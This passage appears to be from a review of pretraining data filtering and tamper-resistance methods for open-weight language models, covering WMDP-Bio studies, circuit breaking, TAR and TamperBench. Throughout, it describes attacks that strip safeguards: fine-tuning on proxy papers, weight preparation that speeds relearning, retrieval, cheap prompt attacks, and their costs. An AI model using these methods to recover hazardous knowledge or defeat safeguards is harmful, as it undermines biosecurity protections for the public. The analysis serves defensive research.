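Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which Anthropic published the same month. They pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples, and tested the models' dangerous knowledge with WMDP questions.

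Anthropic's best filter reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over random guessing. For O'Brien and colleagues, the same calculation gives a reduction of about half on the robust questions with the weak filter, and 84% on the cloze questions. The studies differ in too many ways to say which filter was better. Anthropic's study covered more kinds of weapon and used a model of undisclosed "medium" size, and its unfiltered model scored only a little above chance. Anthropic found no significant loss on MMLU, code or prose at its chosen threshold.

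Other developers can learn more from a filter that failed. Chen and colleagues compared six ways to detect harmful documents, ranging from a search for listed names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Because they had no labelled documents, they tested the methods on harmful and harmless ones written by language models. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole training set.

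Combining the two in a two-step filter produced a model that scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without filtering, though the combination should have worked at least as well as the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test. A developer therefore cannot rely on a classifier's accuracy score to show that a filter works. The convincing test is to train models with and without the filter, which is far more expensive than running it.

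Data filtering in general depends on good labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, calls obtaining them at scale a critical challenge.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only one paragraph matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They point out that models can learn from very small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in passing on those pages.

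The researchers' models were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They labelled a sample of text using a larger model's internal features, some of which respond to medical topics. They then trained a small classifier on these labels to score every token in the training data. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

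They tested two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the text as context, but the training software ignores how well the model predicts them. In removal, the software also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. On a page about soft cheeses, for instance, a token filter could hide the name of a mould and keep the advice on humidity.

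Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The largest model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, and one of these models answered a common health question by saying that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

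The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the range of models trained. For models trained in this way, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the smallest model would have used about a 900th of the largest one's compute. The figure also refers to the compute needed to pretrain a model to the same level. Teaching medicine to a finished model takes much less.

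Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. An ordinary open-weight release may have ten times that many.

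When Rathi and Radford randomly switched some token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. This also removes some general knowledge, and larger models recover only part of it from the remaining text.

Token filtering may be more precise than document filtering, but the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford compared many settings on 521-million-parameter models and found that token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested both methods on models of up to about a billion parameters, measuring loss on test questions, which rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In the largest models, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, while token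 filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Both methods therefore raised the loss about three times as much on medicine as on biology, so token filtering had a larger effect without being clearly more precise. This comparison is rougher because it has only one setting for each method at that size.

### Why filtering suits facts better than behaviour

Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that trained models on data filtered for toxic or otherwise harmful text. Even after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

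O'Brien and colleagues then ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. They found that filtering harmful text had not produced a durable safeguard, because the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack.

They explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts, such as the result of a particular experiment. Such a fact may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model that has never seen them usually cannot work it out from the rest of its training data. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to carry out any request, and it doesn't depend on rare information. Even after the worst pages are removed, a model can learn insults from novels and film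 scripts, and it can learn to follow instructions from recipes.

Removing examples of harmful behaviour from training data may make safety training harder. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes needs such examples to learn to avoid the behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may hold for propensities but doubt that it holds for scientific knowledge. Their hypothesis fits the results so far, but those results come from small models and only a few kinds of content.

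Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. They think this is because the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words form a toxic sentence. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents might therefore end up with a model that knows less about the topic but is harder to train to refuse only questions about it.

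In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue against removing hazardous knowledge. They trained models to give hazardous answers when a special marker was present and to refuse the same questions without it. A 14-billion-parameter model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions after ordinary refusal training and 33 after training with their method. Across 24 runs, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, though the correlation was moderate. But the method works only when a company runs the model and controls the marker, so it is not an alternative to filtering for a small open-weight developer.

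Much of the help that developers worry about, such as working out why an experiment failed, takes both specific facts and general scientific reasoning. A model can learn that reasoning from texts on chemistry, medicine or engineering, so filtering out biology papers would probably leave most of it in place. WMDP-Bio, which tests facts, would not detect this reasoning.

### What benign biology is lost

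The filters remove a great deal of harmless text. On a test set that included web pages, fewer than half the documents flagged by the keyword list contained proxy knowledge. The classifier corrects only some of these errors. O'Brien and colleagues published a small random sample of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data:

- medical papers, including one on possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease
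- a report on immune cells in lung transplant rejection
- a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics
- a news story about the effect of Covid-19 on oil prices
- an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

Some of these are plain mistakes. The sample also included French translation exercises, perhaps because the team had trained the classifier only on English. A small developer working in another language could expect more such errors, and proxy documents that an English keyword list would miss.

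The removal of medical papers is harder to fix with a better classifier because useful and dangerous biology overlap. Lee and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of WMDP-Bio questions with those of ordinary virology questions from MMLU. About 43% of the ordinary questions fell within the region that contained most of the WMDP-Bio ones. Chen and colleagues found that the main drawback of filtering too aggressively was lower performance in chemistry and biology.

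General test scores can hide this loss. A model could lose most of its knowledge of viruses with little effect on its MMLU score, because virology is only one of the test's 57 subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues measured benign biology separately, they used high-school and college biology and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but it means their finding of little collateral damage does not cover the subjects a vaccine researcher would care about most.

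O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the small change in general scores that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be right for models of this size, but removing too much could do more harm to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers would normally reject as poor. Mohri studied quality filters, not hazard filters, but the finding suggests that a developer short of training data would lose more by mistakenly discarding millions of harmless pages.

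A university hospital or vaccine laboratory may find the filtered model less useful than an unfiltered one of the same size. Its staff could make up for some of the loss by retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the model's context, but someone with harmful aims could do the same.

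## How much fine-tuning and retrieval does a filtered language model withstand?

Filtering withstands fine-tuning much better than refusal training does, but it gives little protection when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers did not bring them up to the level of the unfiltered model, although the computing time for such a run costs only about $50. The filter's protection in practice therefore depends on whether an attacker can get suitable text and whether they need to retrain the model at all.

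### Fine-tuning on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the proxy papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 steps, or weight updates. They attacked each model four times and averaged the results. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end.

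This result is more impressive because the collection includes the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions, so the models were trained on the test's source material. The attack was also longer than any other that the team could find published figures for, among attacks on language models with at least a billion parameters. The longest earlier one ran for 3,000 steps, and safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred.

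When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, the models' scores on proxy knowledge did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the filter by accident, though it might undo refusal training that way.

Filtering was less effective against some attacks that don't change the weights. When the prompt included sample questions with their answers, filtered models revealed more than models with circuit breaking. Tampering with internal activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores considerably, but not their cloze scores. The team suspects that the models learned a general trick for choosing among options from this attack. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted both attacks better than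 filtering alone.

The people who built the defence also ran all these attacks. They tried to make the attacks strong, but acknowledge that a different one might recover more. This possibility should be taken seriously because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands of examples, while outside testers have so far found no method that lasts beyond several hundred steps.

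### An outside test of the same models

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the filtered and unfiltered models that EleutherAI released. They started from the observation that two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Before fine-tuning, an attacker can convert one set into the other with little computation and no extra data or training.

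They fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for about 300 steps, with and without this preparation. They measured accuracy both on the examples used in training and on others that they had held back. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Model | Training examples | Held-back examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, prepared to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
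| Unfiltered, prepared to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The preparation erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training examples. The reverse preparation made the unfiltered model appear about as resistant as a filtered one, although its training data had included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once an attacker uses the first preparation.

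The held-back examples support a weaker conclusion. The gap there shrank from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs the remaining 6 points could be chance. Some of the recovery may also be skill at taking the test, a possibility O'Brien and colleagues reduced by training on papers instead and dropping the guessable questions. Even so, the filtered model reached 54% after a very short attack, close to the 52.8% the unfiltered model scored on the full test before any tampering. A developer should not cite the 10,000-step result as a guaranteed minimum.

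Rosati and colleagues' mathematical argument explains why no such guarantee follows from removing the data. Suppose a tiny model predicts *y* as *a* × *x*, where *x* is always 1 or −1 and the right answer is *y* = *x*. With *a* = 0 the model answers 0 every time, so its answers contain no information about the right ones. Its error is:

½(*a* − 1)²

The slope of this error at *a* = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and every answer is then correct. One step was enough, even though the model had learned nothing of the task before, because the input it needed was already in a convenient form. A filtered language model may be in a similar position if learning general biology has prepared it to learn virology quickly. Rosati and colleagues present this as a limit on what developers can certify, but say that filtering can still be useful.

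### Why some studies report much faster recovery

Filtering also looks weaker in studies that use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers until they could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much text as one that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model.

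Glarou and Jaggi ran the same kind of test on a model of about a billion parameters, after filtering out the most medical fifth of its training text. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, or about 16 papers of the average length in the WMDP-Bio collection. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on 3,000 times as much text, and it did not fully recover.

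The difference probably comes mainly from what the studies measured. A model can predict most words in a medical paper from the paper's style, its common vocabulary and the surrounding sentence. It can learn to do this from a few papers, so its average error falls quickly even if it has learned few medical facts. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, which a model has to find in particular documents. The studies also differ in subject and model size, so nobody can convert one figure into the other. The factual test is more relevant to biosecurity.

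Larger models do not seem to be much harder to retrain by this measure. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model, with 113 million parameters, needed about 130,000 tokens, slightly more than the largest, which had trained on nine times as much text. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. If this also holds for biological facts, attacks will take a smaller fraction of pretraining compute as models grow.

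### What the computing costs

The formula for training compute gives a rough price for O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Their models have 6.86 billion parameters, and each run used 305 million tokens:

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

During pretraining, each of the team's Nvidia H100 processors averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, one processor would need a little over 6 hours for the run. The team's software also repeated some calculations to save memory, so it used about 8.3 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, which raises the time to nearly 9 hours. At $4 an hour, the run would cost between $25 and $35.

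Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a similar figure from the recorded running time. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues assume this covers all four runs, so one run would take close to 10 GPU-hours and cost about $50 at $5 an hour. If the 17 hours were for a single run, it would cost $170. Casper and colleagues also put the cost of such attacks at tens of dollars.

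Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe $50 as the cost of recovering the lost performance. The original result supports only a partial recovery at that cost, because the filtered models were still below the unfiltered one after the full run. The cost of a complete recovery is unknown, but it is at most the cost of training an unfiltered model of the same kind. The original training took about 15,600 processor-hours, or roughly $62,000 at $4 an hour.

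Several things could raise the price between these limits. An attacker may need a few failed runs to find settings that work, and would soon run out of new text, since the whole collection contains only about 150 million tokens. Larger models also cost more per token. The same run on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten times the compute and cost $250 to $350 if the processors ran as efficiently, which a determined person with some savings could still afford.

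O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more. Maiwald and colleagues add that some actors may not yet know how to fine-tune a language model. The skill is becoming less of a barrier as AI systems get better at writing and running code, and only one person in a group needs it.

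### Is suitable text the real bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if computing is cheap, the filter's strength may depend on the scarcity of the text an attacker needs. As evidence, they note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a great deal of expert time.

The WMDP figure is a poor guide to the attacker's costs because it includes the cost of writing test questions, which retraining a model doesn't require, and covers cybersecurity as well as biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and researchers who register can download the finished collection. Data is therefore hardly a bottleneck for an attacker retraining a model on the proxy knowledge used in these experiments.

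O'Brien and colleagues reasonably expect text that would help someone do real harm to be harder to assemble. Selecting and checking it would take expertise, and some important laboratory knowledge may never have been written down. The people best able to assemble it work in specialist laboratories or state weapons programmes, and they need a language model's help least.

This argument has two weaknesses. Recognising that a paper is relevant takes less skill than understanding it well enough to use it, so a person could collect documents that they need a model to explain. The work also falls only on the first attacker, who can then share the collected text or the retrained model. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents their filter removed. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning on it.

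AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search, probably make data collection cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues had models do much of their data work in 2025, using Llama to build the filter and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 exam questions from scientific abstracts. People no longer need a company's permission to use a strong agent for such work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Chinese company released the model with tools for running agents at scale. Kimi K3 scores close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks.

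This is indirect evidence. Agents can most plausibly take over finding and sorting public papers, while checking whether a procedure works still requires a laboratory or someone who knows the subject. Still, the argument from data is weaker now than it was in 2025. It also has a gap even without agents, because anyone who has collected the right documents for fine-tuning can put them in the prompt instead, and then the filter has to withstand retrieval.

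### Putting the information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested retrieval with questions that Claude wrote from 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP-Bio papers. They asked Claude for questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard, but that anyone could answer after reading the abstract. The closed-book version of the test gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

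The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. One would expect this, since the filter removes facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking was a better defense because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic even when the answer is in the prompt. But none of the models, including those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning and an open-book prompt together. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has yet developed a safeguard against retrieval that also resists tampering.

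Retrieval may restore less of a filtered model's ability in practice than it did in the test. The researchers gave the model the one abstract that contained the answer and designed the questions to be easy for anyone who had read it. In a real project, the user or the model would have to work out what to search for, notice which sources were wrong and combine many of them. Experts are better than other people at finding answers online in their own field. Models may also search better in fields they know, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one with the same tool.

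In a footnote to the original paper, O'Brien and colleagues gave another reason not to worry much about retrieval. They argued that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the tool without the model. This assumes the attacker lacks access to the information, but some attackers may instead lack the time or training to make sense of it.

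### O'Brien's reassessment

By late 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, had come to consider filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety, since attackers can fine-tune the model or supply the information in context. The experiments had already shown both weaknesses, and the paper discussed them, but O'Brien regrets that it was too optimistic because it concentrated on what filtering could do. O'Brien thinks it should have presented filtering as a useful method that fails against someone who holds the weights.

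O'Brien also withdrew the argument about search tools, saying it relied too much on how people used chatbots in the summer of 2025. O'Brien knows how to code and could do the work unaided, but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. This experience was a counterexample to the argument, because it showed that a model can be valuable to someone who already has all the information by doing the work for them.

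The comparison with programming is persuasive for planning, reading and analysis, but less so for laboratory work, where an agent cannot run an experiment and correct its mistakes as easily as it can with code. The comparison still refutes the footnote's general claim. If a model can help an expert who already has the relevant knowledge, the fact that a novice could search for that knowledge does not show that the model adds little.

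O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous knowledge later and from reasoning about it in context. Known techniques cannot do this at any scale, so the obstacle is scientific. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and wants open-weight developers to invest in tamper resistance now.

Some readers disputed how much this mattered. One had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another argued that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering mostly release weak models. O'Brien cited Moonshot, which had said it filtered training data to limit hacking ability in a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. O'Brien thought the company's own test results looked weak, but considered the model too capable to dismiss.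 The critic replied that the weights Moonshot planned to publish would probably be for a lesser model than the one it was demonstrating. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering, while O'Brien had become less so.

These replies are about how companies use and advertise filtering. They don't rebut the technical point that a filtered model can learn from new data or use what is in its prompt. If few developers filter at all, overconfidence in filtering is a smaller problem than O'Brien fears, but that doesn't make the models safer.

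### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

A model that reasons well enough might not need the documents that filtering removes. When the filtering study first appeared, one reader objected that a model could derive dangerous information from its general knowledge, or piece it together from traces in news reports, fiction and ordinary science. Preventing that would mean removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that the model would be of little use for anything else.

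Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can arise from text that a filter has approved. Research they cite gives some support to this possibility, since language models inferred general facts from hints scattered across their training data. O'Brien and colleagues' results cannot settle the question, because a 6.9-billion-parameter model that answers in a single turn has little chance to reach new conclusions by reasoning.

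The objection is weaker for precise facts. A model that understands chemistry may derive a principle that is absent from its training data, but it cannot deduce the result of a particular experiment on a particular virus, and much of WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of such results. Better reasoning is more likely to help by narrowing the possibilities, suggesting what to search for and inferring more from an incomplete set of documents. If so, it would weaken the filter mainly by making retrieval more effective.

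Research from 2026 addresses this question only indirectly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods for removing facts from finished models, using three language models and three ways of recovering the facts. The facts often came back when the researchers used a different chain of reasoning to reach them, and questions that took several steps sometimes recovered them more easily than direct ones. However, these models had learned the facts before the removal. The facts may have leaked because they were still in the weights, which would not be true of a fact that a model had never read.

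*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) comes closer to the question. It suppresses a model's recall of a well-known algorithm and then tests whether the model can reinvent it, with hints of varying strength. But the suppression rewards answers that do not reveal the algorithm, which could teach the model to avoid the subject without forgetting it. A model that then produced the algorithm might be remembering it. A cleaner experiment would use a strong reasoning model whose training data never contained the algorithm, but this would require an expensive pretraining run.

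### Which attackers the filter still hinders

The filter's effect depends on what an attacker has besides the weights:

| What the attacker does | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|
| Asks the model questions, with no documents or search tool | Hinders them where they need specific facts |
| Removes the refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary text | Still hinders them, because the facts do not return |
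| Fine-tunes on relevant papers | Slows them, by an amount that depends on the method of attack |
| Puts the right documents in the prompt | Hinders them little |
| Fine-tunes and also supplies the documents | No tested safeguard held |
| Downloads a copy that someone else has retrained | Does not hinder them once such a copy exists |

There may be many people in the first two rows, since refusals are so easy to remove. With a filtered model, they get an assistant that complies but lacks many of the facts. This is an advantage over refusal training, but it lasts only until they add a search tool or find a retrained copy.

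The filter only slightly delays a skilled group with money and access to the literature. The hardest case to judge is a novice who runs a filtered model as an agent with internet access. The novice may not know which documents to ask for, and the model may be unable to identify them either. A capable agent might overcome this by searching, and Casper and colleagues want researchers to test that by comparing filtered and unfiltered models on the same complex tasks.

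## What other methods make released weights harder to misuse?

Most small developers never pretrain a model, so they need safeguards they can add to an existing one. Researchers have proposed dozens of these, including circuit breaking, and many take little compute. But someone who has the weights can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers can also distil a cleaned model into a fresh one, or confine unwanted knowledge to weights that they delete before release. In small experiments, these two approaches resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but at full strength they take about as much compute as pretraining.

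### Circuit breaking

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, called activations (4,096 of them in O'Brien and colleagues' models). You can picture this list as an arrow whose direction depends on what the text is about. Circuit breaking changes the arrow's direction for text on a chosen topic and is meant to leave it unchanged for other text.

The developer collects benign text and text on the unwanted topic, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Write *h*(*x*) for the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *h′*(*x*) for those of the model in training. With *b* for a benign text and *u* for an unwanted one, training reduces this sum:

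*r* × ‖*h′*(*b*) − *h*(*b*)‖ + *s* × max(0, cos(*h′*(*u*), *h*(*u*)))

The distance term, multiplied by *r*, grows as the activations on benign text move away from their original values. The cosine term, multiplied by *s*, is largest when the new and old activations on unwanted text point the same way (a cosine of 1) and disappears when they are at right angles (a cosine of 0). The developer chooses *r* and *s* to balance preserving the activations on benign text against changing those on unwanted text.

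Suppose a layer used only two numbers, and the original activations on a virology sentence were (3, 4). If the new activations are also (3, 4), the cosine between the old and new activations is 1. If they are (4, 3), the cosine is still 0.96, but if they are (4, −3), it is 0. The later layers learned to process (3, 4), so they can make little use of (4, −3), and the model's answer becomes incoherent.

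The developer usually trains only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to several layers. It should merge these into the model before release, since users could otherwise run the model without them.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the method, also tried an older loss that pushes activations towards one fixed random direction. Training with that loss failed to converge, while the cosine loss was more stable. Leaving examples of refusals out of the benign text made the model more robust but less capable.

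### Training against simulated attacks

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for tampering with its activations. The training software searches for a small change *δ* to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model behaves well despite the change. If *L* measures how badly the model behaves, the goal is:

min over *θ* of max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *δ*)

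When O'Brien and colleagues added this to circuit breaking, the combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone but tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning itself. At each step the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If *A*(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack *A*, training reduces:

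average over *A* of *L*_harm(*A*(*θ*)) + *λ* × *L*_retain(*θ*)

Here *L*_harm is high if the attacked copy shows the unwanted behaviour. *L*_retain combines the model's error on ordinary text with how far its activations on that text have moved from their original values. The developer uses *λ* to set how much ordinary performance matters.

A tiny model shows what TAR is looking for. Suppose it predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is always 1 or −1 and the right answer is *y* = *x*. Its error is:

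½(*ab* − 1)²

If *a* and *b* are both 0, the model always outputs 0. The slope of the error is also 0 for each weight, so ordinary training steps don't change them. TAR searches for weights from which the simulated attacks make similarly little progress. But if someone first moves *a* and *b* to 0.1, four training steps of size 1 bring *ab* to about 1.1, and the outputs are nearly right. So a model that resists the simulated attacks may still be vulnerable to one that starts differently.

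A newer method, SEAM, is meant to make a model useless if an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful text. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the main term in its training objective as the cosine between two gradients, which are the directions in which the weights would move to reduce the error on harmful text and on ordinary text. Training pushes this cosine towards −1, which makes the two directions opposite. Each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks should then make it worse at everything else.

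### How the safeguards hold up in outside tests

These methods did much worse when other researchers tested them. In a 2025 benchmark by Che and colleagues, circuit breaking resisted tampering better than the alternatives, which is why O'Brien and colleagues say they chose it. However, none of the benchmark's fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 16 steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency in two earlier tests.

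The broadest comparison so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacked models complied with everything but had lost most of their ability, so they would have been of little use to an attacker.

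The benchmark scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. The undefended version scored 0.88. A variant of circuit breaking called CRL scored 0.87, and TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12.

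TAR's improvement came with a large loss of capability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a loss for a safeguard that still failed.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. On two of the models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% without stopping the attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

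Some defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. A safeguard like this might help a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It would not stop someone trying to remove it, since harmfulness was at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack.

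Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on 64 examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests in general, not how much biology it knows, so its results do not directly measure how well a safeguard suppresses biological knowledge. The best evidence on that is still O'Brien and colleagues' test, in which training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking without teaching the model any biology.

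An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. When Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, attacks that needed little compute and no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They argue that such defences wrongly assume the attacker has to teach the model something new. Their own defence, ART, includes one of the attacks that need no fine-tuning in its training, and it lowered these attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%.

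Newer methods for removing knowledge have often faced only weak tests. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been prompted to withhold a topic, in this case the Harry Potter books. On 500 questions, a prompt written to reverse the effect raised the prompted copy's score for revealing the content from 4.5 to 37.6, almost the level of an unrestricted model, but raised the *DUET* model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The *DUET* model is clearly better at resisting such prompts, but this test is little help in judging a model whose weights anyone can retrain.

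### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Circuit breaking may be more useful as a supplement to filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the two methods had slightly different strengths before any attack. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more on the cloze questions.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped mainly against sample questions in the prompt, retrieval, and tampering with activations. It hardly changed scores on the ordinary tests. It helped only slightly, if at all, against fine-tuning, and fine-tuning combined with retrieval still defeated both safeguards.

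The combination therefore mostly helps against people who use the model as released. Fine-tuning, even on harmless text, will probably remove the circuit breaking and leave only the protection from data filtering. That is still better than circuit breaking on an unfiltered model, which would then have neither protection.

Circuit breaking can also help with behaviour that filtering handles badly. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked against attempts to get Maini and colleagues' models to comply with harmful requests.

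### Training on false biology

Besides filtering some facts out of a model's training data, a developer might train the model on false ones. An attacker would then have to correct the model's errors as well as fill its gaps. Anthropic researchers had reported some success in changing a model's beliefs with artificial documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried the same approach on biothreat proxy knowledge.

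They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers from the WMDP-Bio collection in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice. The other replaced much of the content with nonsense based on school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data of filtered models.

On multiple-choice questions, the false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material during fine-tuning. On the other tests they gave no benefit, and they often raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge. This is odd, because false statements should not teach a model the real material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced unrelated errors instead of a coherent set of false claims.

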